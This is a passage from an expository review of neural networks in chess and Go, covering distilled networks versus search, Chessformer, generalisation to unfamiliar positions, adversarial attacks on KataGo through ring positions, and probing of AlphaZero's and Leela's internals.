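or about 4%. In a match of 100 games it might draw seven or eight and lose the rest. The largest student trails its teacher by 412 points, which predicts a score of about 9%. The same-answers claim is therefore false for both if it means that the network plays as well as the search.

The network's individual moves also match Stockfish's only loosely. In smaller experiments, a network with 9 million parameters picked Stockfish's top-ranked move in 63% of test positions. Its ranking of all the legal moves correlated with Stockfish's at only about 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many positions have several moves of nearly equal value.

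The puzzle results look much better for the student than the ratings do. It solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations, yet its rating is 171 points lower, which predicts a score of 27% in games between them. A puzzle always contains a line that stands out from the alternatives, and the solver needs only a few correct moves. In a whole game, a player has to choose well in dozens of positions without such a line, and one mistake can lose the game.

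The student isn't especially fast either. Ruoss and colleagues timed the players on 1,000 opening positions. The largest student averaged 57 milliseconds per position, compared with 116 for Leela with 400 simulations and about 4 for Leela's policy alone. The student took about half as long as the search, which was 559 points stronger. A large network can use up much of the time it saves by not searching.

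Adding parameters helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million gained 234 points, and doubling to 270 million gained another 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap to Stockfish. In their comparison of network depths, networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. The dip at 4 layers suggests that chance plays a considerable part in single training runs. If each additional layer let the network calculate further ahead, we would expect the gains to continue beyond 16. The results don't rule out learned look-ahead, but they give no sign that doubling the layers from 16 to 32 increases it.

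### How far the ratings can be trusted

The largest student is best known for its rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against bots on the same site, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, in the configuration that produced the labels, was rated 2713. Stockfish was clearly the stronger player in the tournament, so the student's 2895 against people cannot be on the same scale as the ratings against bots.

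Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference. People often resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the student more time to make a mistake. Few people play against bots, so the two groups' ratings may have diverged. Bots may also punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because none has been evaluated at the slow time controls of classical chess. They also note that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings. The tournament is a better guide than online ratings for comparing a network with the search that trained it, because both played in it.

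The student also had some help from Stockfish in winning positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves needed, but the researchers recorded all such cases as a winning chance of 100%, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five had the same label. In one game against a person, the smallest student could have forced mate in three and instead played a check that led to mate in five. One such detour is harmless, but the student keeps no record of its plans, so it may start a different winning plan at every move and never finish one.

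To prevent this, the program checked whether the student rated its five best moves above 99%. If it did and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among the five. This help came only in positions that were already won, so it did not help the student reach them. It may still have saved points or half-points that the student would otherwise have lost, and the ratings include those. Changing the labels might fix part of the problem, but a search does not have this problem because it can count the moves to mate.

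Another problem with calling the student "searchless" is that it tries every legal move and compares the results before choosing one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) fairly describes this method as emulating a search of depth one. The method raised Leela's rating from 2292 to 2418 and AlphaZero's from 1777 to 1992, although the networks stayed the same.

Ruoss and colleagues tested a stricter alternative by training small networks to predict Stockfish's best move in a single pass. With equal amounts of training data, these networks were 252 points weaker than those that rated every move. Part of the gap may come from the training, because a best-move label doesn't show how good the other moves are. Still, the playing strength of the single-pass networks is the proper measure of what a network can do in one evaluation.

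### The strongest networks in 2026

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a smaller network. The network that learned from Stockfish receives a chess position as a line of text, which places the two ends of a long diagonal far apart even though a bishop can cross it in one move. Chessformer treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and learns how strongly each should influence the others in a given position. For example, a rook's square can have strong links to the squares along its row and column. The main network has 191 million parameters and was trained on data from games that Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move.

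The tournament ratings are anchored to the largest student's 2299, so they are roughly comparable with the earlier ones. Chessformer's policy alone reached 2374, with a margin of error of 37 points, and evaluating every legal move raised this to 2466. The policy needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, while the student needs 427 billion, 56 times as many. Miłosz and colleagues call Chessformer the strongest searchless network in play between engines. Since Chessformer did better with fewer parameters, the student's gap to Stockfish probably had causes besides its size. The way the student represents the board may have wasted many of its parameters, though the two networks also learned from different teachers.

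Even so, on these figures Chessformer's policy would score only about 6% against Leela's older network using 400 simulations. Eight years of work on such programs have made the raw network much stronger without making search unnecessary.

Monroe and colleagues also put Chessformer inside the full Leela engine and played it against the same engine with an older network of similar size. When the older version ran about 160,000, 320,000 and 640,000 simulations per game, Chessformer led by 112, 111 and 105 Elo (each ±7). These figures measure the benefit of a better network when both sides search, not the benefit of search. Without search, the policies of the same two networks were 278 Elo apart.

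Search apparently made up for much of what the older network lacked, although about half the games were draws, which compresses rating differences. Yet the lead hardly shrank when both sides had four times as much time. If the better network only provided conclusions that the other engine would reach with a little more search, we might expect the lead to shrink faster. This is weak evidence, because the stronger side also got the extra time, but it is some reason to think that Chessformer's advantage includes judgements that take a lot of search to reproduce.

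### What a given amount of search costs in training

Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied how much each program searched at play time. A lightly trained program could match a heavily trained one by searching longer. Jones found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much at play time. This trade-off held down to a search of a single position, the minimum.

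For a fixed playing strength, this means that the computation needed at play time, S, falls with the computation spent on training, T, roughly as

S ∝ T^(−1.18)

because 10^1.18 is about 15. Suppose the same rate held for chess and the network stayed the same size. To replace 400 simulations with one evaluation, the training would have to grow by a factor of 400^(1/1.18), or about 160. Someone who wanted to analyse a single game would do better to search. A website that answers millions of requests a day might prefer to pay for the training.

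The example is only an illustration, since Jones used small Hex boards and the rate may differ in chess. More training also usually goes with a larger network, which needs more computation for each evaluation, so Jones counted computation rather than simulations.

His result fits the idea that a network mainly stores the benefits of search, since training and search can replace each other at a steady rate. But that rate relates strength to compute and doesn't show how the network achieves its strength. A network might need fifteen times less search because it has met many similar positions or because it has found a rule that makes the search unnecessary. Two players with the same rating may also be strong in different positions, so training can replace search on average but not in every position.

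### Comparisons with perfect play

Elo ratings compare imperfect players with one another, but in some endgames a program can work out the best moves exactly, so researchers can count a network's mistakes. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) did this for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type. They used 22 endgame problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White wins each by half a point if both sides play perfectly, and often only one or two moves keep the win. They also used versions of the same problems in which safe stones separate the contested areas, so that an exact solver can analyse each area by itself and combine the results. A third set contained 126 easier positions from perfectly played games.

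| Positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |

The percentages are averages over five runs. On the two harder sets, the strong network did better without search than the weak network did with 100 visits. Husna and Müller then increased the weak network's search in steps to 102,400 visits, and its accuracy on these problems reached only about 60%, roughly what the strong network achieved without search. The strong network's advantage is smaller in terms of time, because it took 53 times as long to search the same number of visits. Even so, its single evaluation matched a search by the weak network that would take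 about 1,900 times as long. The figures are rough because each set has only 22 problems, but a better network clearly saved a great deal of search.

As searches grew longer, the strong network's accuracy rose at first and then began to fall. In one modified problem, a search of about 1,600 visits chose a winning move at P9. With more visits, the estimated value of P9 dropped and the program switched to C5, which loses. KataGo's estimated win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so more visits could not reliably separate them from the winning ones.

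Husna and Müller also describe an earlier chess study in which Haque and colleagues compared Leela with endgame tablebases, which record perfect play for positions with few pieces. Leela found more of the best moves with more training and with deeper search. But in some positions the network alone picked the right move and a small search replaced it with a wrong one. Even the strongest network with a deep search made mistakes in some difficult five-piece endgames.

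A search can replace the network's correct move with a wrong one, because MCTS depends on the network's value output as well as its policy. Suppose the policy gives the correct move a probability of 0.60 and a wrong move 0.30, but the network estimates the value at 0.10 after the correct move and 0.25 after the wrong one. The first simulations go mostly to the correct move. Later simulations shift to the wrong move because its average value is higher, until it has the most visits. A longer search may follow the lines far enough to reveal the mistake, as long as the estimates further on are accurate.

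In such positions, the policy contains useful information that the value output lacks. This suggests that a raw network is more than a fast, imprecise copy of a search. But the problems are unusual because they allow almost no margin for error, and a search of 100 visits improved the average result on all three sets.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student network can in principle be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose White's real chances in a certain type of position are 60%, and quick searches of four such positions give estimates of 52%, 57%, 65% and 66%. If the network lacks the capacity to reproduce each estimate and learns one general judgement instead, it will predict their average, 60%, which is more accurate than any of the four. This only works if the errors tend to cancel out. If quick searches regularly overrate a certain kind of sacrifice, the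 network will learn to overrate it too.

Ruoss and colleagues think that a student trained in their way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher, and theirs falls well short. They also tested whether a better teacher would help, by training 9-million-parameter networks on labels that Stockfish had spent 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 seconds on. The resulting students solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles. Ten times as much search brought no clear benefit, so label errors did not limit these students, which could not yet fully learn even the 0.05-second labels.

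Monroe and colleagues report that Chessformer surpassed the network that generated its training data. But that network used a search of 600 positions per move to generate the data, so Chessformer could be stronger than the network alone and still weaker than the network with search. Leela's ratings with and without search suggest that search made the network much stronger.

Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, playing Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the other side cannot break despite its advantage. Only one move held the draw. Their largest network, an earlier version of Chessformer, gave that move a policy probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions, which would have taken it less than three minutes at its 2017 speed, and reported an advantage of +7. An advantage of +3 already corresponds to a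 winning probability of more than 99%, and Stockfish's estimate stayed above that level for more than 100 further moves.

In another game, Leela trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4, the move its network ranked first, with a probability of 37%. The trap depends on a white pawn on b2. When Monroe and Chalmers removed that pawn, the probability of the advance fell below 5%, and the network rated Black's winning chances lower even though White was now a pawn down. A comparison based on general resemblance, or a simple count of material, would probably have missed the difference. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation took several more moves to show that it was in trouble.

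These are the best examples so far of a network immediately giving an answer that a strong search failed to find in the time available. But Monroe and Chalmers chose them as illustrations, so we cannot tell how common they are. The network was also trained on data from Leela's own search, not from Stockfish. Leela's search might have evaluated both positions correctly, and it did play the right moves in the games.

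Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Chessformer without a stronger teacher. They had the released network play itself without search and increased the probability of moves that turned out better than its value output had predicted. They also penalized it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. After 2,000 training steps, one version solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, compared with 93.9% for the original. Its success rate in finding forced mates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%.

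The network's playing strength barely changed. The highest-rated version gained 16.6 Elo (±8.3) and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Since this was the best of many versions, part of its lead may be luck. Training the original directly on puzzle solutions raised its accuracy on new puzzles to 96.8% but lowered its rating by 258 points. Evidently a network can become much worse at chess even as its tactics improve greatly, so high puzzle scores are poor evidence of general understanding.

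Miłosz and colleagues then looked at the 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network had chosen a wrong move. The two versions with a penalty tied to the original network corrected similar shares of these positions.

| Probability the original gave to the solution | Wrong positions | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21% to 22% |
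| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

In 71% of the positions that the original network got wrong, the solution was its second choice. Self-play mostly moved such second choices into first place. This agrees with other evidence that the last layers of these networks sometimes override a winning move that earlier layers have found.

The training method partly explains this limit, because it can reward only the moves that the network plays. The network played about two million moves, 1,024 in each of 2,000 steps. A move with a probability of 1% rarely came up, so training had few chances to reinforce it if it was good. Much longer training might correct more of these errors. AlphaZero's search has an advantage here because it also tries moves to which the policy gives a very low probability, so a good one can still enter the next training target.

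## How the network copes with positions unlike its training data

Most of the ratings and puzzle scores so far come from positions much like those in the networks' training data, where the stored-answers view and the new-concepts view both predict good moves. Their predictions should differ for unfamiliar positions. For example, a player who has only seen games with one queen a side can still find a fork on a board with three white queens if they understand forks, but has no similar position to draw on if they only compare the board with ones they remember.

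Generalization tests can overstate or understate what a network understands. It may do well on a strange board because the parts are familiar, and it may do badly under changed rules even though its concepts are sound. For example, understanding king safety doesn't help in a game without a king. The fairest test keeps the rules and the goal and changes only the positions.

### Chess positions left out of training

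In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had labelled with Stockfish. Before training, they removed boards that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece: those with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, and those where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions, less than half a percent.

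The network picks from a list of 1,968 conceivable moves, and nothing prevents it from picking an illegal one. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice from the list would be legal less than 2% of the time.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice | Puzzles solved in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | – |
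| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Games, extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Games, bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The network's knowledge of the rules carries over well. It made only four illegal moves in the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles. All four moved a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its own king, and there were 342 chances to make this mistake. A network can learn how a knight moves from ordinary boards, because the rule doesn't depend on the number of knights. The low error rate on pins is more impressive, because a pin depends on how at least three pieces are placed.

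The drop in solved puzzles, from 58.8% to 54.7%, is small. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in fifteen tries. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, averaging 3.4 moves against 3.7, which may have made them easier, so the real drop may be larger. The result still counts against any version of the stored-answers view in which the network compares whole boards. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the network compares parts of boards, because an extra queen may stand far from the pieces involved in a winning combination that appeared many times in training.

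Agreement with Stockfish falls much further in positions from ordinary games, partly because these often have several good moves, as Mészáros and colleagues point out. On 347 of the 1,000 boards with extra pieces, the player had fewer than five legal moves, so choosing legal moves at random would have matched Stockfish on at least 14% of the whole set. Many of those 347 were probably lost positions where the choice of move hardly mattered. The 30.5% agreement on the extra-piece boards is therefore poor evidence for either view.

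The shuffled starting positions are more revealing. The network opened with d4 or c4 in 695 of 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in only 267. These pawn moves are standard first moves in ordinary chess, and the network seems to have kept to them regardless of how the pieces behind the pawns were arranged. It also made 34 illegal moves, although only pawns and knights can move at the start and a beginner who knew the rules would make none.

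The most extreme test used boards with the two kings, three to fifteen white knights and two to four white rooks. Nine in ten of the network's moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. Such a board can easily have 50 or more legal moves, so picking one at random would match about as often. White can win in many ways with so many extra pieces, so a move that differs from Stockfish's is not always a mistake. Even so, the network's ability to choose good moves carried over much less than its ability to make legal ones.

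### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 through 4 out of 20. Each pair played 100 games. In ordinary chess the network scored 61% and came third of six. In Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order but the goal stays the same, it scored 36% and came fifth. By the Elo formula, these scores put it about 78 points above its average opponent in ordinary chess and 100 points below in Chess960.

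Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network took over a sensible position instead of a strange starting one. It still did much worse than usual. The ordinary games began from standard openings, many of which must have occurred in its training data. Its opponents search the same way in both kinds of game. A good part of the network's ordinary strength therefore seems to depend on familiar types of position, as the stored-answers view predicts, though it still scored 36% in Chess960.

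In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network came last, winning 76 of 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black alone, but its results table and the overall score of 15% fit a total of 76.) We can infer less about concepts from this failure than from the one in Chess960, because the network receives only a description of the board, without the new goal. A grandmaster who hadn't been told the goal would have the same problem.

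On Lichess, the network was rated about 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960, so the researchers called its ability in the two games nearly equal. But Lichess rates the two games separately, and the network faced different opponents in each. People made up 57% of its opponents in Chess960 and only 14% in ordinary fast chess, and people can't use their memorized openings in Chess960. The Chess960 rating also doesn't fit the results well, since the network took about 30% of the points from opponents rated 2041 on average, which would normally suggest a rating near 1900. The tournament is better evidence because it used the same type of opponent in both games.

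The network plays weakly, which limits what can be concluded from these results. Its rating of 1550 is higher than those of about half the players on Lichess, but the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, which has as many parameters, reached 2299 against bots. Part of the difference comes from repetition. The network receives only the current board, so it cannot detect an upcoming threefold repetition, and 41% of its fast games on Lichess were draws. A weak player has few sound concepts to apply to unfamiliar positions, so a stronger network such as Chessformer might not have the same trouble with Chess960. The weaker network's success with unfamiliar puzzles may also be limited to simple tactics, since it failed on four in ten of the familiar puzzles.

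### How KataGo loses to circular groups

Even without search, KataGo's network plays Go about as well as a top-100 European player, and with a modest search it is superhuman, so general weakness cannot explain its failures.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces that the opponent can never fill at once. Every serious player learns to judge whether a group is alive.

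Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An early version beat KataGo without search by getting it to pass too soon, and the researchers blocked this with a simple rule. They then trained the program again, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

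The new attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a closed ring. The attacker then gradually encloses the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

The attacker won all of 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It still won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. When KataGo searched a million positions per move, the attacker won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million it won 72% of 50. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo only because it steers the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

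One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat anyone. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other strong programs in the same way. Because people can explain the strategy, vary it and use it against different programs, the misjudgement must cover a whole class of positions, not just one exact sequence of moves against one network.

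### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developer David Wu began starting some of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. He chose many of these positions in contrasting pairs, for example the same ring with different numbers of liberties. Within about five months, the original attacker could no longer win a game against a version of KataGo searching 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing rings, though these were now at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

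In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. In one, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate any two points directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. They trained a new attacker against each defence.

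| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each attacker in the table won by capturing rings. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the small group inside, but people find all of them about equally easy to handle. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in most games but still lost often to the newest. Tseng and colleagues conclude that its learning did not generalize smoothly between variations. Training did make attacks harder. One attacker began from an early stage of the original attacker and used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 positions per move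 but only 4% at 4,096.

They also found an attack without rings. In certain positions KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and needed to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marked the moves that the rule forbade. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, but did worse than the ring attackers against longer searches. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still lists such attacks among the known flaws of programs of this type.

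### Ladders

Go programs had difficulty with another simple pattern, the ladder, long before anyone deliberately built rings. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends it, and the attacker threatens again. Each side has only one sensible move at every step, and the pattern runs diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. The defender's group escapes if it reaches a friendly stone, usually with disastrous results for the attacker, but is captured if it reaches the edge or an enemy stone. Beginners learn in one of their first lessons to follow the diagonal and see what lies at the end.

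Strong Go programs often misread ladders, especially early in training and with little search. More search corrects many of these errors because a ladder has almost no side branches, but Wang and colleagues report that some mistakes remain even with thousands of simulations per move. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by adding a conventional routine that works out the ladders and passes the result to the network as part of its input. KataGo's good play in ladders is therefore not evidence that its network has learned the concept.

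Learned look-ahead would explain these errors well, because a long ladder can have more steps than a network's layers can follow. A network with a general concept could use the shortcut people use and look along the diagonal for the first stone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks among the convolutional ones. A small addition to each network was trained to predict from its internal activity whether a ladder would succeed. On a set where half of the ladders succeeded, the predictions were right in 59% of cases for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. Better connections across the board evidently help, although a 20% error rate is still high.

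The mixed network also did better with rings. In games that started from ring positions, the original attacker beat it 24% of the time and beat the convolutional network 70% of the time. This seems to conflict with the failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer, but Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million games between strong human players, not on self-play, and did not train a new attacker against either. Since a new attacker has overcome every other defence, the 24% shows only that the mixed network resists the original attacker better than the convolutional network does.

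KataGo can also miss a simple rule that would let a person skip a long calculation. Wang and colleagues constructed a position in which Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting them all. If White plays between two of the groups, Black must connect those two immediately. On any other turn, Black may connect any pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games, probably because one wrong reply in a long sequence is enough to lose.

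### A missing concept or a flawed one

One reading of the ring failures is that KataGo learned local signs that usually go with life, such as plenty of liberties and certain shapes nearby, rather than the concept of a living group. On this reading, the signs are useless in positions that hardly ever arise in self-play. Both sides of a self-play game use the same network, so if it rates rings as safe, neither side has much reason to try to capture one, and the training data seldom shows the mistake. The results of retraining fit this reading well, because KataGo apparently had to learn many of the cases separately, whereas someone who understood why one ring is dead could apply the reason to a larger ring elsewhere. Programs also sometimes overlook the capture of very large groups in unusual positions without any ring, which suggests a wider problem.

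The other reading is that KataGo learned a general concept with a specific fault. Wu suggests that information about a group's liberties travels through the network from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties, so the group appears to have far more than it does. A person counting the posts of a round fence without marking the first may make the same mistake, but that wouldn't mean they have no concept of number. The fault would explain why rings in particular cause such consistent trouble. It is also consistent with a comparison of KataGo's internal activity on boards that differ by a single stone, which found a few features that responded strongly to whether the ring was closed.

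The attackers found these positions by playing an enormous number of games against an opponent that never learned, an advantage no human player has ever had over another. People might also have strange weaknesses under such conditions. That would explain why KataGo has a weakness, but not why it is so hard to remove. People can easily explain the defence to a novice, but the program that went through nine rounds of training remained vulnerable even though it played 18% of its games in each round against the latest attacker.

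An experiment could distinguish the two readings by testing rings that no attacker had selected. Researchers could randomly generate pairs of positions, one with a closed ring and one with a small gap in it, and keep only pairs whose groups have the same number of liberties and, according to an exact solver, the same fate. They would also test long, winding groups that are just as rare in self-play but contain no loop. If the network counts liberties repeatedly, it should misjudge dead groups when the ring is closed but not when it is open, whatever their size or location. If it never learned the concept, its errors should depend on how rare a shape is, so it should misjudge the winding groups as often as the rings.

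The researchers could then retrain the network on small rings in the corners and test it on large ones in the centre. If the network has a single fault, correcting it should improve its judgement of all rings at about the same rate, whereas a network that learns case by case should improve mainly on rings like those in the new training data. The retraining done so far resembles this second step but cannot replace it, because a new attacker would look for the rings that the network still misjudges. Even if retraining had corrected 99 rings in 100, the attacker might still win most of its games by using the hundredth. Random test positions would show how far the correction had spread.

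Until someone does this, the flawed-concept reading better explains why rings are special. But retraining has repeatedly failed, which makes it doubtful that KataGo has the same concept of a ring as a human player. Once a human player has understood a few rings, their concept covers every ring.

### Why more search helps so little

The raw network's mistakes matter more because search is slow to correct them. Against the original attacker, KataGo won 2.7% of its games when it searched 4,096 positions per move and 28% when it searched ten million, about 2,400 times as many. If it kept improving at a similar rate, it would need another hundredfold to thousandfold increase to win half its games. Searching ten million positions already takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

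Search is so inefficient here because it relies on the network that makes the mistake. The network evaluates the final position of a line as if the ring were safe, unless the line continues almost to the capture. Because a safe group needs no rescue, the policy also gives little probability to moves that would save the ring, and the search rarely tries them. Extra simulations mostly add copies of the same wrong estimate to the average.

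Whether search can correct a network's mistake depends heavily on how many moves the mistake lasts. In one problem, Shih and colleagues' network misjudged the first two moves of the solution but gave accurate values from the third move on. A search that looks three moves ahead gets past such an error. With a ring, the misjudgement can last for dozens of moves. Husna and Müller found a similar failure in an endgame problem with a single winning move, K1. KataGo's estimated chance of winning after K1 stayed below 40%, and beyond 25,600 visits it spent nearly all of its search on a losing move.

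A search that does not rely on the network's evaluation can stay correct even when the network misjudges an unfamiliar position. The solver that Shih and colleagues used stops following a line only when certain stones are provably safe or the opponent has captured them. The network is used only to choose which moves to try first, so a bad choice wastes time but cannot produce a wrong answer. In one problem the network ranked a slower way to win first, and one version of the solver ran about 300,000 simulations on it before finding a proof with a better move. This method works for small areas with a clear goal, but nobody can yet use it for a whole game of Go.

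The search that trained KataGo's network has the same blind spot, so the network could not have learned the right answer from it. An amateur who sees that a ring is short of liberties can judge the position in moments, but KataGo often misjudges it even after examining ten million positions.

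## What has been found inside the networks

The games that KataGo lost cannot show whether its network lacks the concept of a living group or has a faulty one. Good moves are also ambiguous, because a network could arrive at the same sacrifice by remembering a similar case, applying a rule of thumb or doing a short calculation. Researchers have therefore examined, mostly in chess, what networks compute between receiving a position and producing a move.

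### Probes, patching and ablation

A network's internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. AlphaZero's chess network produces 16,384 per layer for every position. A probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers from one layer to predict a fact about the position, such as whether the opponent is threatening checkmate. Researchers train it on positions where they already know the answer and test it on new ones. If it does well, the layer contains that information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

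The network may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose a probe can detect from the fifth layer whether White has castled. The network may use this fact to judge the king's safety, or the layer may only carry the positions of the king and rook, which the probe itself combines. The probe may also be detecting something that usually accompanies castling. The board already determines facts such as whether there is a threat of mate, so a layer can't add information about them, only make it easier to extract. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with probes that read the raw board or an untrained network.

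To learn whether a network uses the information in its activity, researchers have to change that activity. In ablation, they set part of it to zero and see whether the network's output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two boards that differ in one detail and copy part of the activity from the second run into the first. If the original move becomes much less likely, that part must have held information about the detail, and the move depended on it. A common measure of the effect is the change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%, or one of 90% to 67%.

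Ablation can mislead because a part's activity may never be zero in normal play, so the network may fail only because its activity has become abnormal. Patching is less disruptive because the copied activity comes from a real board. Both methods can underestimate a part's importance when other parts do the same work.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so any human concept inside it must have come from the game itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such concepts in all 20 layers of the network's main body and at many points during a million training steps. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety, mobility and threats. They added 116 of their own, including forks,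 pins and features of pawn structure.

For a concept with a numerical value, the probe computed

prediction = w · z + b

where z is the layer's activity and w and b are the probe's own parameters. A penalty on large weights made the probe rely on few of the 16,384 numbers. The researchers tested it on positions from human games and scored it with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

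Early in AlphaZero's training, Stockfish's overall score for a position could hardly be read from the network. Accuracy began to climb after about 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. The network's value output mostly followed material early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

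Information about checks and possible captures of the queen became easier to read over the first few layers, while information about threats of mate became easier to read throughout the network. Threats in general and the difference in piece counts were easiest to read in early layers, perhaps because the network uses this information for an intermediate calculation and then discards it or encodes it in a more complicated way. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, could not be read at any layer.

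Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that the network had absorbed a step of search. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore an exchange in progress because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's network apparently took the coming capture into account. McGrath and colleagues also argue that if a probe can read a threat of mate from the network, the network must look at least one move ahead, since the threat is a move that the opponent has not yet made.

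These findings are evidence that the network does more than compare boards by how similar they look. But they are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, and any network that plays well would probably contain something that correlates with king safety. The researchers also probed only for concepts people already had, so they could not find anything unknown to human players.

### A knight sacrifice inside Leela

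Stronger evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, playing by its policy alone. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one.

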